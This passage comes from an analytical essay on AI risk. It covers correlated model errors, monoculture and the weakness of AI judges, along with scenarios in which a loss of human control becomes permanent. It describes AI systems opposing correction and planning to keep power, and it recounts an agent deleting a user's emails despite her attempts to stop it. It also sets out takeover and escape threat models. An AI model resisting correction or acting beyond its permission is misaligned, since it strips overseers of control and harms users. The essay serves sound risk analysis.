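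A correct national total doesn't help a city with too few patrols. The errors in many actions can't be averaged out at all because, as Hägele and colleagues point out, an agent in the real world usually can't go back and try again. If one coding agent in ten wipes a hard drive, the nine intact drives don't restore the lost files.

### Many systems with the same fault

Institutions can make the same errors even when they don't share a metric. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) explains that when many institutions use the same model, it makes the same mistakes in all of them, and they lose the benefit of having several decision-makers. Researchers call this "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of planting a single crop.

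Buying AI models from different companies protects less against shared failures than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. Better models may therefore fail less often, but when they do fail, more of them may fail at the same time.

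*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) warns that models can agree more than chance predicts simply because they all find the same questions hard. Kim and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing only the models' wrong answers, although the models could still all choose the same wrong answer because it is tempting.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with 20 employers, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have had no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, about 20% had none. Some of them were probably poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, but the others had few places left to apply.

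Using one model to check another has a similar weakness. In the same study, models used as judges overrated less accurate models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. An overseer who consulted several AI auditors might get the same wrong answer from several of them and mistake their agreement for confirmation.

Monoculture is partly a choice, however. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research finding that many tasks have several equally accurate models that make different predictions about the same person. Institutions could look for models whose mistakes differ. That would help with errors in the models, but institutions that all rewarded the same bad metric would still push their systems in the same direction.

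### What would make a failure permanent?

Clarke gives five reasons why people might fail to take back control, and only one involves resistance by the AI. An organization that gives up a harmful system may lose to competitors that keep it. People who profit from the system may lobby against regulation. It is hard to prove that anything is wrong when the figures look good. Society may come to depend on AI while people lose the skills to replace it. Finally, the AI systems may oppose attempts to correct them.

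In a comment on Clarke's essay, the AI researcher Rohin Shah writes that he considers dependence on the AI and opposition by it the main reasons to expect a failure to be permanent. If he is right, poor grounding weakens one of these causes but may leave the other in place.

One of Clarke's historical examples is farming, which may have made people less healthy on average for thousands of years because it brought epidemics, hard labor and a poorer diet. But without anyone needing to plan it, farming communities grew larger and displaced hunter-gatherers, and after some generations farmers could not have fed themselves any other way.

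The British takeover of New Zealand required far more understanding. Trade made the Māori better off at first, and each tribe needed guns because its rivals had them. In 1848, the British bought over 30% of the country for around 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. They later broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars to keep control. A poorly grounded AI might become as hard to give up as farming, but it probably couldn't outmaneuver its opponents as the British did.

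People depend on an AI only if it is useful, and if it fails every month, they stay practiced at doing the work themselves. But if a system fails only once in 20 years, the people who remember the old methods may have retired by then, and the schools that taught them may have closed. The most dangerous kind of dependence may therefore involve AI that works well in ordinary conditions but badly in unusual ones.

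Clarke compares giving up AI to giving up electricity. If research showed that electricity would eventually make the future worse, people would argue about the research and look for ways to modify the power grid, but they would be unlikely to switch it off. Doing so would destabilize society and could lead to war. People might fully understand a proxy failure and still decide that ending it would do too much harm.

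Lost influence over culture might be harder to notice. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that people know when they have lost their jobs or when their votes no longer count. If AI-made stories, recommendations and companions gradually changed what people value, people might never feel that they had lost anything, and so would have no reason to resist. A recommender could contribute to this change without representing human values at all. The argument is difficult to test because someone could always interpret contentment as a sign that the change had already happened. Most of the effect in the persuasion experiments faded within months, which counts against the idea that a few conversations could cause such a change, but years with an AI companion might have a different effect.

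The table applies these distinctions to the main stories.

| Story | What could make it permanent | What poor grounding would change |
|---|---|---|
| Part I: easily measured goals | Competition, dependence and misleadingly good figures | It weakens organized resistance by AI but leaves the other causes |
| Part II: influence-seeking | AI systems that plan to keep their power | It probably prevents the story |
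| Captured sensors | AI control of weapons, data centers and information | It probably prevents the ending |
| Production web | Competition and dependence, then well-defended factories | It may keep the companies from succeeding |
| Gradual disempowerment | People's loss of economic and political leverage | It slows the loss wherever institutions still need people |

### When people respond badly

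Most stories about an AI takeover assume that people defend themselves fairly well, so the AI in them has to be extraordinarily capable. Kendiukhov's 2026 essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, questions that assumption. A moderately capable AI might cause a catastrophe in a society that responds badly to new technology.

Kendiukhov cites several real blunders. A programming error at OpenAI once reversed a model's reward signal, so training pushed it toward the sexually explicit text that human raters had marked down. The team was asleep and noticed only when the training run had finished. At Meta, a director of alignment connected an AI agent to her email, and it began deleting messages despite her attempts to stop it, until she ran to her computer and halted it. Kendiukhov suggests that in the future a company might leave out a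 safety method because it raised costs by 2%, or a government might order a lab to switch off its safeguards. In the most extreme scenario, AI systems and human sympathizers slowly develop a deadly virus, partly in public, and nobody with the power to stop them does so.

That scenario doesn't show that poorly grounded AI could cause a catastrophe on this scale. Kendiukhov's systems are slightly better than people in the fields that matter, so they must understand a great deal of biology. The incidents at OpenAI and Meta are evidence of carelessness, but people noticed both and could stop or correct them.

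Kendiukhov also describes AI safety researcher John Wentworth's view, which fits poor grounding better. Wentworth thinks disaster is most likely to come from "slop", meaning unreliable research that looks sound. In his scenario, early AI systems appear to have worked out how to control stronger ones, so people build the stronger ones and the method fails. The early AI doesn't have to plan anything, as with the honest but mistaken research described earlier.

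The permanent damage in Wentworth's story still comes from the stronger AI, so people who think such AI is a long way off have little reason to expect this disaster soon. For people who expect such AI within a few years, poor grounding in today's research assistants is an additional danger.

Some readers of Kendiukhov's essay doubt that low-competence failures would cause extinction. One commenter argues that AI research depends on chip factories, laboratories and much else, so a large disaster would probably stop AI development before it killed everyone. In the commenter's example, AI becomes good at hacking but stays bad at writing secure code. Scams and faulty software make the internet almost unusable, people return to paper, and chip production mostly stops. Recovery from this catastrophe could take a long time, but people would survive and AI would be weaker than before. Another commenter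 hopes that a near miss with severe damage would make organizations more careful.

*Catastrophe through Chaos* is a 2025 post by a member of the AI safety organization Apollo Research. In its scenario, AI takes six months to three years to go from transforming the economy to surpassing people at everything. War, misuse, a power grab by a company or country, and AI that escapes human control all become serious risks at about the same time. Everyone's behavior makes sense given the pressure they are under. People keep using AI that sometimes misbehaves because its benefits seem to outweigh the harm from each accident. Institutions fail to coordinate, and eventually one of these risks leads to irreversible harm.

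This is the author's median scenario for a catastrophe, but not for the future as a whole. Its AI is far too capable for the scenario to support a claim about poorly grounded systems. But if the irreversible event were a war between countries racing to build AI, human decisions would cause the permanent damage, and the AI would not have to defeat anyone.

### Where the skeptics stand

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of existential risk, which helps explain why skeptics can reject one kind of AI disaster and take another seriously. A decisive risk is a sudden, large event, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI. An accumulative risk builds through smaller harms that weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

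In Kasirzadeh's main example, set in 2040, fake videos and personalized propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of household devices to attack power grids, governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society might survive any one of these problems, but together they leave it much less able to cope with the next shock. Kasirzadeh does not estimate how much damage a society can take before it collapses, so we can't judge from the example whether a collapse is likely.

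Part I of Christiano's story resembles an accumulative risk because the harm builds up slowly. But the story doesn't need a collapse, because people could permanently lose control while staying fairly prosperous.

Sudden extinction would be hard to bring about. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes a report by the research organization RAND on whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate damage to the climate. RAND found that AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own at that time, but that it could cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to do so, gave it access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

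The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, rejects the decisive kind of risk. He writes that nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI, or whether it is possible, and that making language models larger will not be nearly enough. But he calls the experiments behind the Hugging Face break-in reckless, comparing them to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a highway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" and thinks companies could avoid even that by following sensible safety rules.

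One reader replied that the best models scored no more than 2% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 early in 2026 and had solved it by September. Progress that fast makes it hard to be sure which abilities are still far away, and Newport's forecast of limited harm depends partly on that judgment. His criticism of the companies doesn't, because the break-in did not require superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that their focus on slow social harms roughly matches Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks. But Kasirzadeh's account relies heavily on attackers such as hackers, while Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned about ordinary companies and other organizations that use AI to advance their own interests. They also differ from Kasirzadeh in thinking the resulting harms would be extremely serious but probably not existential.

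Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it. They would strengthen democracy and the free press, build early warning systems and protect whistleblowers. These measures would help against proxy failures of every size, and society can take them without first settling how well AI understands the world. But the harms they expect from AI include a weaker press and weaker democracy, so a society that waited too long might have lost some of the institutions it needed to recover.
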